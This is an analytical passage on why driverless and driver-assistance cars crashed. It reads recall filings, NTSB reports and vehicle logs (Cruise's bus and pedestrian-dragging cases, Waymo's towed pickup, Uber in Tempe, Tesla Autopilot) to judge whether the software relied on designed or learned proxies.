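Jang instead compares the mix of crash types. This doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish any. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. This is some evidence against a widespread problem with fixed objects on public roads. But the share could also be lower because driverless cars have more crashes of other kinds, and Jang excluded parking-lot crashes.

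A high crash rate wouldn't prove that a system relied on a proxy. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% above the human rate, at 3.6 crashes per million miles against 3.48. But Waymo's rate is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles, and human drivers would also have had about two over that distance.

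## Reading recall filings: wrong predictions about towed and articulated vehicles

A recall filing sometimes shows what the software was responding to, because the company has to describe the defect to NHTSA. Crash counts rarely show this, though they can show that a failure keeps happening. Cruise and Waymo each filed a recall after their cars hit a vehicle in plain view, a bus in Cruise's case and a pickup truck in Waymo's. Both companies blamed a wrong prediction of how the other vehicle would move.

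### How to read a Part 573 report

The box headed "Description of the Cause" seldom helps a reader find a cue. Of 14 Part 573 reports that Cruise, Waymo, Avride and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox filed between August 2022 and August 2026, ten have an empty box or the letters "NR". Cruise and Waymo filed nine of the 14 and gave no cause in any of them.

A recall filing can leave out the cause of a defect, because NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) has no clause requiring manufacturers to state it. NHTSA does ask for the cause in an older template, the *Safety Defect and Noncompliance Report Guide for Equipment*, but only as guidance.

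Companies that fill in the cause box may only repeat the defect. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns robotaxis that could drive off without detecting a person lying beside them, and it lists the cause as the vehicle possibly not detecting such a person. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) is more useful because it attributes unnecessary lane crossings near intersections to mislabeled double-parked vehicles, unexpected routing changes and poor attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic.

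The defect description usually contains more detail. Conditions joined by "and" are the most valuable part, because an engineer could vary each one in a test. An "or" often means the company has put several faults under one recall number. The component box can also help. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) gives no cause but names the "Collision Detection Subsystem", and in the utility pole recall Waymo listed the map as a separate component.

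A company must also explain how the recalled equipment differs from similar equipment that it left out. For software, the difference is usually a version number or a release date. The end date normally marks the repair, but the start date may not mark when the fault appeared. Waymo gave March 17, 2022 as the start date for both the pickup recall and the utility pole recall. Two different faults are unlikely to have appeared on the same day, so the date probably marks the start of that generation of equipment. Dates in filings can also be wrong. The pickup filing says Waymo's safety board made its decision in February 2023, ten months before the collisions, but Waymo presumably meant 2024.

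The remedy may show what kind of repair the company made. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes videos of Avride cars changing lanes into other vehicles. Before NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2026, Avride had installed the updates it later reported as the remedy. They limited sideways maneuvers and blocked lane changes when the system identified a potential conflict. Limits like these can prevent crashes without changing a faulty network.

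Long answers sometimes run past the space on the form and continue in a separate attachment, which is worth finding.

### The articulated bus in San Francisco

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco at about 10 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) and a blog post, Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, give the same sequence of events:

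1. The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car. The system detected both sections and recognized that the bus could bend.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section completely hid the front section.
3. The system kept predicting a path for the hidden front section and assumed that the rear section would follow it.
4. Within a few seconds the bus slowed down. The rear section was in full view, but the system still expected it to move forward with the front.
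5. The car braked too late.

The system estimated the motion of the front of the bus without reliable data, and gave that estimate priority over what its sensors were measuring at the rear. Expecting the rear of a bus to follow the front is reasonable only if the software has such data.

The forecast only had to be wrong briefly for the car to hit the bus. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car and the bus are moving at 9 metres per second, 10 metres apart, when the bus brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If the car starts braking 1.5 seconds later, at 6 metres per second squared, it stops about 3 metres behind the bus. If it starts 2 seconds later, it hits the bus at a closing speed of about 8 miles per hour.

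If half a second separates a crash from an uneventful stop, the system could have made the wrong prediction much more often than it hit anything. This matters for Cruise's claim that the problem was exceptionally rare, which Cruise supported with extensive simulations showing that similar incidents were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions.

Cruise traced the fault to a software release on January 12, 2023. The recall covered 300 vehicles running any version of that release or an early version of the next one. The date is good evidence that a software change introduced the fault, so a permanent sensor limit is an unlikely explanation. It also weakens Cruise's reassurance that its cars had driven over a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind, because only the miles from the last ten weeks could have exposed the fault.

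The date doesn't show what the engineers changed. They might have installed a newly trained predictor, added hand-written code for articulated vehicles, or altered the tracker in a way that exposed an old weakness in the predictor. The date also doesn't prove that the previous software would have stopped in time, since that version may have had other problems with buses. Someone would have to replay the crash on the older version to find out.

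### The pickup in Phoenix

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had a passenger and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles, all of which had new software by January 12, 2024.

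Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, meaning that the two vehicles kept pointing in different directions. According to the recall filing, this could happen because the pickup's rearmost wheels had a large steer angle. On a pickup facing backwards, the rearmost wheels are the front wheels, which steer.

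An ordinary trailer behaves differently. Let ψ be the angle between the towed vehicle and the tow truck's direction of travel, v the tow truck's speed, and L the distance from the hitch to the wheels on the road. Let δ be the steer angle of those wheels, positive if it pushes the vehicle out to the same side as ψ. If the tow truck drives straight and the wheels don't slip, then

dψ/dt = −(v / L) × sin(ψ − δ) / cos δ

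With straight wheels, δ is zero and ψ shrinks towards zero. At 10 metres per second and with L at 4 metres, ψ falls from 20 degrees to below 2 degrees within a second. But if the wheels are turned by 20 degrees, the right-hand side is zero when ψ is 20 degrees, so ψ stays at 20 degrees and the wheels stay about 1.4 metres out to one side for as long as the tow truck drives straight.

A predictor that treated the pickup as an ordinary trailer would therefore expect it to swing back into the turn lane almost at once, leaving the Waymo car's lane clear, and would repeat this mistake in every new forecast. Waymo's filing describes the pickup as "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle", which fits this explanation.

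However, Waymo did not disclose which way its cars predicted the pickup would go. The cars may instead have based the prediction on where the pickup's nose pointed, as in the worked example of the truck towed backwards. In Phoenix the nose pointed roughly back towards the approaching car. A car that predicted the pickup would drive towards it would probably have braked hard, so the trailer explanation looks somewhat more likely.

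The second collision is important evidence against chance. If the software handled this arrangement of vehicles wrongly, two cars running it would probably fail in the same way. If instead each car's sensor independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the pickup at the wrong moment, the chance of it happening to both cars would be one in a million. The second collision also makes a hardware fault in one car unlikely. A map error at one location is unlikely too, because the tow truck had been driving for several minutes between the collisions.

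A systematic fault may come from hand-written rules rather than learned networks, since cars with the same software share both. The two collisions count as one encounter when estimating a failure rate. Waymo did not mention whether any of its other cars passed the tow truck safely. If some did, the failure would look less inevitable.

### Learned or hand-written?

Both cases are grade 3, but Cruise's account is more specific. Waymo identified the conditions for failure but not the wrong forecast itself. Cruise identified the cue, which was the expected motion of the bus's hidden front section, and what actually mattered, which was the motion of the rear. The case met part of the test for a proxy, at least briefly, because the bus slowed and the forecast did not change. To test the other part, Cruise would have to change the expected motion of the front section while the rear moved as before.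 Its simulations may have included such a trial, and publishing the result could raise the case to grade 4.

Neither company disclosed whether the failing part was trained, so that entry is "unknown" for both.

These assumptions may be learned proxies, because ordinary traffic would teach them. In almost every recording a company could collect, the back of a bus follows the front, and a trailer straightens out behind the vehicle pulling it. Either pattern would be a context-bound cue.

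But an engineer could write the same assumptions by hand. Trackers commonly keep an object in memory for a while after the sensors stop detecting it, and predict its position from its last known speed. A Kalman filter can do this whenever no new measurement arrives. If the tracker did this for the front of the bus, and a rule tied the rear section to the front, the result would match Cruise's description. Cruise wrote that the system predicted the bus "would move as connected sections", which sounds like an explicit model of two linked boxes. Cruise also developed, tested and installed its repair within two days, which would be quick, though not impossible, for retraining a network.

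An engineer might use the trailer equation without δ for the pickup. The hand-written layer that Cui and colleagues added to their predictor, which ties a vehicle's motion to its heading, could also have led to a wrong prediction here.

The bus case therefore looks more like a designed proxy than a learned one, while the pickup case could be either. The two kinds can also combine, for example if a hand-written tracker passes its estimate for the hidden front section to a trained predictor that has learned to rely on such estimates because they were usually right.

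### Other recalls for wrong predictions

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which covers 80 vehicles, identifies a cue even more clearly. On June 3, 2022, a Cruise car was turning left as an oncoming car approached in a lane for buses and right turns, at about 40 miles per hour where the limit was 25. The Cruise car predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The other car went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Cruise told NHTSA that the other car's position in the right-turn lane had reasonably indicated a right turn.

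The lane is a context-bound cue, and in this case the car's speed was evidence against it. Taking a corner with a radius r of 12 metres at 40 miles per hour (17.9 metres per second) requires a sideways acceleration of

v² / r = 17.9² / 12 ≈ 27 m/s²

This is nearly three times the acceleration of gravity, far more than ordinary tires can supply. The driver could only have turned by braking hard first.

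A trained predictor might have learned to rely on the lane, but older hand-written predictors also assume that vehicles follow the lanes on the map. The planner also contributed, because a safety feature that Cruise calls the "reflexive planner" stopped the car in the intersection. This is a grade 3 case, with the trained part marked "unknown". Cruise emphasized that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. The police put most of the blame on the other driver, and according to the attachment, Cruise filed the recall at NHTSA's suggestion.

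Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) followed a collision in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025 and covers 270 vehicles. The defect arose when a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. At more than 40 miles per hour, the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep coming, and choose its own path accordingly. The cue was probably the creeping motion, which often means that a driver is about to pull out.

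The limit of 40 miles per hour could come from a hand-written threshold or from braking distance. At 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour and only 15 metres from 30. The robotaxi might make the same wrong prediction at lower speeds and still have room to recover. Zoox confirmed the limit by simulation and analysis, which fits the braking explanation slightly better. The case is grade 3 because Zoox set out the conditions for failure, but whether the predictor was trained is again "unknown".

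Recalls for unnecessary braking give less information about the cue. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles and lists three possible explanations: a wrong prediction about a road user following closely, reduced sensor precision at close range, or a mistaken response to a risk ahead. Cruise did not match these explanations to individual crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, while Cruise (2024) identified eight that might be related and disagreed with the agency's conclusion.

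Zoox filed a similar recall in March 2025. In one of the crashes behind it, a motorcycle riding between lanes in San Francisco quickly approached a Zoox test car from behind and crossed from the left side of the lane to the right. According to Zoox (2025), the software incorrectly predicted a collision and braked too hard, and the motorcycle hit the car from behind. The predictor may have extrapolated the motorcycle's sideways motion at a constant rate, but Zoox did not identify a cue. Zoox's preliminary view was that the behavior was not a defect, and it filed the recall in light of NHTSA's position. Both braking recalls are grade 2 because the filings describe a recurring situation without a cue or a precise set of conditions.

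## Reading investigations that had access to vehicle logs: Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

In a recall filing, a company describes a failure in a few sentences of its choosing. A car's logs record what the software computed at each moment, such as the class it gave an object, the path it predicted and the maneuver it chose. For two serious crashes, investigators published much of this record second by second. In each crash, the car hit a pedestrian at night, several seconds after detecting her.

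### The Uber crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The software's mistakes appear elsewhere in the report, in a table investigators built from the car's data.

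| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Did the forecast use her earlier motion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Yes |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane | Only while the class stays the same |
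| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | Yes |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | No |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | No |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Not stated |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car had slowed from 45 to 43 miles per hour. According to the log, it was slowing for a planned right turn, though someone watching a video might think it was reacting to her.

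The full table shows that the classes went back and forth until 1.2 seconds before impact. According to ISHN's *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision*, the NTSB's preliminary report gave them as unknown object, then vehicle, then bicycle, which makes it sound as if the system gradually identified the object.

### How the class decided the path

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, explains how the software used an object's class to predict its path. The software gave each object a goal typical of its class, then combined that goal with the object's tracking history (its previous positions) to generate possible paths. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the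 car's path.

Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier motion history. If Herzberg walked at a normal pace of 1.4 metres per second, she crossed about 4.3 metres of road between the first detection and 2.5 seconds before impact, more than the width of a typical lane. But the software had by then classified her as a bicycle for only a tenth of a second, so the usable history covered about 14 centimetres. With so little motion history, the goal presumably determined the forecast.

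The lost history also affected the car's attempt to avoid her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so the plan sent the car towards where she was heading. The plan stopped being workable 0.3 seconds later.

Classing her correctly might not have been enough, because the software gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still use such a person's observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it continuously classed them as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between intersections, so this gap did not come from a lack of experience.

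A correct forecast would have been useful until quite late. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.9 metres per second, and the logged speeds put it about 48 metres from the point of impact. Full braking would have taken 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to build up. In that time the car would have covered about 26 metres and slowed to 15 metres per second. It would then have needed another

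15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres

to stop, for a total of about 42 metres. So the car had just enough room at that point, if its brakes responded at once.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 metres left, and stopping in time would have required a deceleration of more than 8 metres per second squared. Tempe police calculated that the car could have averaged about 9 on that road, but Uber's software would not brake that hard. Instead, it waited one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software still couldn't prevent the crash within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

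### Which of Uber's faults came from training?

The NTSB describes the discarded history, the missing crossing goal and the braking delay as features of the system's design. These look like rules that engineers wrote, whether or not a network did part of the prediction. The class assigned to an object was therefore a designed proxy for the direction it would move.

The log provides a near-test of this proxy. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the class changed several times while Herzberg probably kept walking much the same way, and the forecast changed with the class. But each change of class also removed the history, so either or both could have changed the forecast. The published rules don't fully explain the forecasts. A newly assigned "bicycle" class with no history produced a forecast of standing still at 2.6 seconds and of travel along the lane at 1.2 seconds. The NTSB notes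 that path prediction depended on numerous other factors.

The classifier is a better candidate for a learned proxy, since companies nearly always train their perception systems. Accounts differ on why it never identified a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system could class an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, and NBC Boston quotes an NTSB document to the same effect. If so, the system used being near a crosswalk as a proxy for being a pedestrian, though engineers could have written that rule too, rather than the classifier learning it.

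The NTSB's final report is inconsistent about why the system failed to class her as a pedestrian. One passage attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk. The later analysis says that the system could identify pedestrians but did not predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk. The second account is more likely, because the rule about predicting such pedestrians' paths from their observed motion would be pointless if the system could never recognize them. The classifier may instead have had trouble classifying a person beside a bicycle. It could have relied on the wheels and frame as a cue, or its training data could have contained few people pushing bicycles. The log records the classes the system assigned but not the features of the scene that produced them.

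Limited sensing is unlikely to explain the crash, because radar and lidar both detected her more than five seconds before impact and the system reported no sensor failures. A British test also suggests that the task was feasible. Thatcham Research recreated the crash using a standard Volvo of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its system was driving, either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.

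After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the braking delay. It then ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time.

This is strong evidence that better software could have prevented the crash, but it doesn't isolate a cause. The NTSB notes that the new version also included other changes, and it classified the pedestrian correctly from early on. With a steady "pedestrian" class, even the old rules might have predicted the crossing from her motion. A grade 4 test would replay the crash twice on the old software, changing only the class between runs and keeping the history the same.

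The Tempe crash is therefore a grade 3 case. The entry for whether the failing part was trained is "no" for the rules that predicted an object's path from its class, and "unknown" for the classifier. Uber's crash history would have given an outsider little warning of either fault. Its cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car.

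### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then drove on with her underneath it. Cruise (2024) released its law firm's report on the crash, with a redacted root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent as an appendix. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two documents and adds further speeds read from their graphs.

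| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection |
| −7.7 | Rising | The system predicts that she will cross the car's lane |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | About 18 | The system loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
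| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The system commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her, and the system classes this as a side collision |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | Rising, to 7.7 at most | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Not stated | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

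The part of the system that predicted the pedestrian's path was trained. Exponent calls it an "end-to-end deep learning-based prediction model", which is unusually clear for a public record. According to Koopman, it predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. That prediction was correct, since she left the lane in time.

Koopman objects to how the car used the forecast. The car gained 8 miles per hour in the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent in its lane. He argues that this may have broken a California law requiring drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The law also lets drivers protect the pedestrian in other ways, so a violation isn't certain, but the extra speed left less time to deal with a surprise. Accelerating was a planning decision, and nothing in the published log shows that the predictor relied on a misleading cue.

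About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car's impact, its system's forecasts were consistent with the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. The system checked whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, but not whether they might collide with each other.

The system lost track of her within a second of the Nissan's impact, while the Nissan was carrying her on its hood and roof. A network trained mostly on upright people might well fail to recognize someone in that position, but the public version of Exponent's analysis doesn't explain why the system lost track of her. The Cruise car eventually braked because it detected that the space ahead was occupied, which didn't require recognizing a person.

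### Could the Cruise car have avoided the first impact?

Exponent and Koopman use the same log but reach different conclusions.

| Point in the sequence | Exponent | Koopman |
|---|---|---|
| She crosses the car's lane | Does not list the acceleration as a cause | Accelerating reduced the time left to react |
| The Nissan hits her | The car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to this | The car should have treated this as a warning |
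| She lands in the car's lane | This was the last moment at which a braking command could have prevented contact | The car could have avoided her if it had responded immediately |

Exponent and Koopman agree about the physics of the last second. Exponent put the deadline for a braking command that would avoid contact at 0.78 seconds before impact, which already allows for the delay in the brakes. The pedestrian landed in the lane at that same moment. Koopman is right that an instant response would have prevented contact, but it would have left the software no time to detect her. The actual command came 0.53 seconds after the deadline. An earlier command within that interval could have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

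Koopman's case is stronger for the Nissan's collision. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from where it would hit her. Exponent's deadline implies that the car needed about 6.6 metres to stop from a slightly higher speed, so it could have waited two seconds after the Nissan's collision and still stopped in time. Exponent concluded that the car might not have stopped in time even if it had reacted to that collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures unless the redacted calculations explain it.

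Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allows 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, longer than the 2.9 seconds between the two collisions. But adding the two times overstates the difficulty, because a car takes longer to cover the same distance when it is braking. A driver had about 2.1 seconds to react before the 0.78-second deadline. Most drivers in Exponent's range would still have been too slow, although a quick one might barely have stopped in time.

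So a car that treated a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake could have avoided the impact, and Cruise's software did not treat it that way. Exponent lists the failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter the car's lane as a contributing factor. But Cruise wrote in a blog post that its car "unavoidably struck her", which is a stronger claim than Exponent made.

### How the type of collision stood in for the person's position

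After a collision, Cruise's software chose a maneuver based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The software made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but after a side collision it responded less cautiously and pulled the car over to the outermost lane.

The software located the impact by looking up where it had last tracked the object. The pedestrian was low down and very close to the front of the car, where the lidar sensors could hardly detect her. Only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classed the impact as a side collision.

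The car could move safely only if nobody was in front of it or underneath it. The software used the type of collision as a stand-in for that information, which is normally reasonable because a person who touches the side of a car is usually still beside it afterwards. But the pedestrian was under the car. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the left side throughout, and the system briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

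The collision type was a designed proxy, since engineers had assigned a different maneuver to each type. It meets the first half of the test almost by definition, because changing the collision type changes the maneuver. It also meets the second half, because the pedestrian's real position under the car did not change the decision to pull over.

Losing the "pedestrian" classification mattered less in San Francisco than in Tempe, because Cruise's software treated everything other than a vehicle or similarly large object as a person when choosing its response to a collision. Exponent concluded that the error in locating the pedestrian contributed to the pull-over, but the intermittent classification did not.

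A map error also contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, which met the requirement for where to pull over. But the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though it had misclassified the collision. Exponent calls the side-collision error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. That ranking makes sense for preventing future crashes, since the side-collision error could happen on any road, but both errors may have been necessary in this crash.

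The car's final stop depended on a different stand-in, a mismatch in wheel rotation. Her body was resisting the car's motion, and the traction control system responded 3.8 seconds after impact. The left rear wheel then fell out of step with the others. At 5.8 seconds the software treated this as a malfunction and entered a "degraded state", a mode for faulty equipment. Exponent says this triggered an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest, which fits Koopman's description of a gradual slowdown.

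The car stopped because wheel slip made it appear to have a fault. The system never recognized that it was dragging a person, so it took the right action by coincidence. If the woman's body had offered less resistance, the car might have continued, for up to 100 feet according to Koopman. A damaged wheel sensor might also have stopped a car with nobody underneath. Exponent and Koopman agree that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

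### What the logs add to the recall filing

In its filing for recall 23E-086, Cruise said that the system "inaccurately characterized" the impact as lateral, and that the same problem could follow a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. This was enough for grade 3. The more direct cause of the pull-over was that the sensors could detect only one of the pedestrian's legs, which gave the wrong position. From the filing alone, a reader might reasonably guess that a network had learned to recognize people by their upright posture. Exponent's analysis makes this an unlikely cause, because the software would have treated an unrecognized object as a person anyway.

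The filing also omits the map error and the wheel slip. It says the car pulled the pedestrian forward but doesn't give the distance or speed. It includes an estimate of how often a similar collision could recur, which could not be worked out from the log of a single crash.

The first crash reports contained even less. According to Koopman, Cruise did not mention the dragging in its reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash, only in the 30-day report. This is a good reason to compare all archived versions of a crash report instead of reading only the latest.

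Exponent's analysis also has gaps, because parts of it are redacted. Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that the redactions cover whole paragraphs and figures, and even the number of camera views. The redactions that most hinder a search for proxies remove most of the description of perception, several of the inputs to collision detection, and nearly all of the account of how the software interpreted the impact. The system's estimate of which direction the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her is also missing.

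Without these passages, an outsider can't tell whether a trained network or a hand-written calculation placed her beside the car. According to the visible text, the software detects a collision when its combined signals exceed a "dynamic threshold". Engineers may have written that part by hand, but it concerns whether a collision happened, not where. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise and warns that it can't guarantee the data was complete. Koopman advises readers to assume both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

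The pull-over is a grade 3 case. The rule that matched a maneuver to a collision type was not trained, and the part that located the pedestrian is listed as "unknown". Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary, but that compares two software versions and doesn't isolate the effect of the cue. Reaching grade 4 would require replaying the impact on the old software with only the pedestrian's tracked position changed, from the side to the front.

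The acceleration through the crosswalk is grade 1 at most. The predictor was trained, but its forecast was right, and no misleading cue appears in the log. NHTSA had opened its investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It reviewed 2,759 reports from Cruise. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. The recall covered only what the cars did after a collision, so the agency never ruled on whether the car should have sped up while the pedestrian was still in its lane.

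## Separating the system from the driver: Tesla and Ford driver assistance

In a serious crash with a Level 2 system, usually the system made an error and the driver didn't correct it. A reader looking for learned proxies needs to know what the system got wrong, but investigators often concentrate on the driver and may describe the system's error in only a sentence or two.

### Who was driving?

Tesla has sold two main Level 2 systems. Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles turns and traffic lights. Either system can be on while the driver does part of the driving. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden Autopilot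 by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

The system can also turn off just before impact. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles, and on average Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. A log showing that the system was off at impact therefore does not rule out a system error.

Manufacturers never learn of many crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla's cars mostly transmit crash data only if an airbag or a similar explosive device went off, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. The car also needs a cellular signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data. Senator Markey's office points out that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that would report them, so the data can miss both minor and very severe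 crashes. Most of Tesla's competitors learn of crashes mainly from customers' claims.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records of these crashes.

### Williston: a truck crossing sideways

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods.

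Tesla said the cameras failed to distinguish the trailer's white side from a brightly lit sky, according to Teslarati, which would be a sensing limit. NHTSA's closing summary of its investigation points to the training data instead. The car's vision system, supplied by Mobileye, recognized vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends and did not treat the side of a trailer as a target. The radar didn't help because it looked for objects moving in the same direction as the car.

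This is a grade 3 case and one of the few in these records with a "yes" for whether the failing part was trained. The rear view of a vehicle served as a proxy for a vehicle in the way. The cue is context-bound because most vehicles a car could run into on a highway are facing away from it. But the limit was partly deliberate, because engineers had designed the emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions and chose the images to match. The training data may also have lacked images of the trailer's side, in which case no cue misled the network. Showing that the network relied on the rear view would require testing it on the same trailer, seen from behind in the same light.

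Two later crashes weaken the bright-sky explanation. In March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot hit a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, before sunrise. In July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, and NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. Tesla had replaced Mobileye's system with its own before both crashes, so Mobileye's images can't explain them. The three crashes form a grade 2 cluster, possibly with more than one cause.

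NHTSA closed the Williston case in January 2017 without finding a defect trend. It also reported a nearly 40% drop in crash rates after Tesla introduced Autosteer, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Closes Investigation into Tesla AutoPilot Crash* (2017). Quality Control Systems, a research firm, later showed that this figure depended on cars with missing mileage data.

### Mountain View: following the wrong line

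On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was in the left lane of a highway in Mountain View, California, where a ramp splits off. It steered left into the gore, the paved triangle between the two roads, and hit the barrier at the far end at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver.

The NTSB found that the vision software's limitations had caused the steering error. Its investigators thought the system had probably lost a worn lane line and followed a stronger one on the far side of the gore. The NTSB also blamed the driver, who was probably distracted by a phone game, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers. Tesla replied that the driver had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds and 150 metres, and that the car had detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash.

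A painted line is a context-bound cue for the edge of a lane. At a gore, the area between two diverging roads, the line that marks the left edge of one road is also visible from the other, and a system that follows the brightest line can steer the car between them. Engineers could have written the preference for bright lines by hand, although the part that finds lines in an image is nearly always trained. The evidence is grade 3, and the "trained" entry is "unknown" because the NTSB did not separate finding the lines from choosing which one to follow.

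The car also sped up from 62 miles per hour in the last three seconds. It had been following another vehicle, and once that vehicle was no longer ahead, the cruise control accelerated towards its set speed of 75. The system used the absence of a vehicle ahead as a proxy for a clear road. This proxy was almost certainly designed rather than learned, since ordinary adaptive cruise control works the same way.

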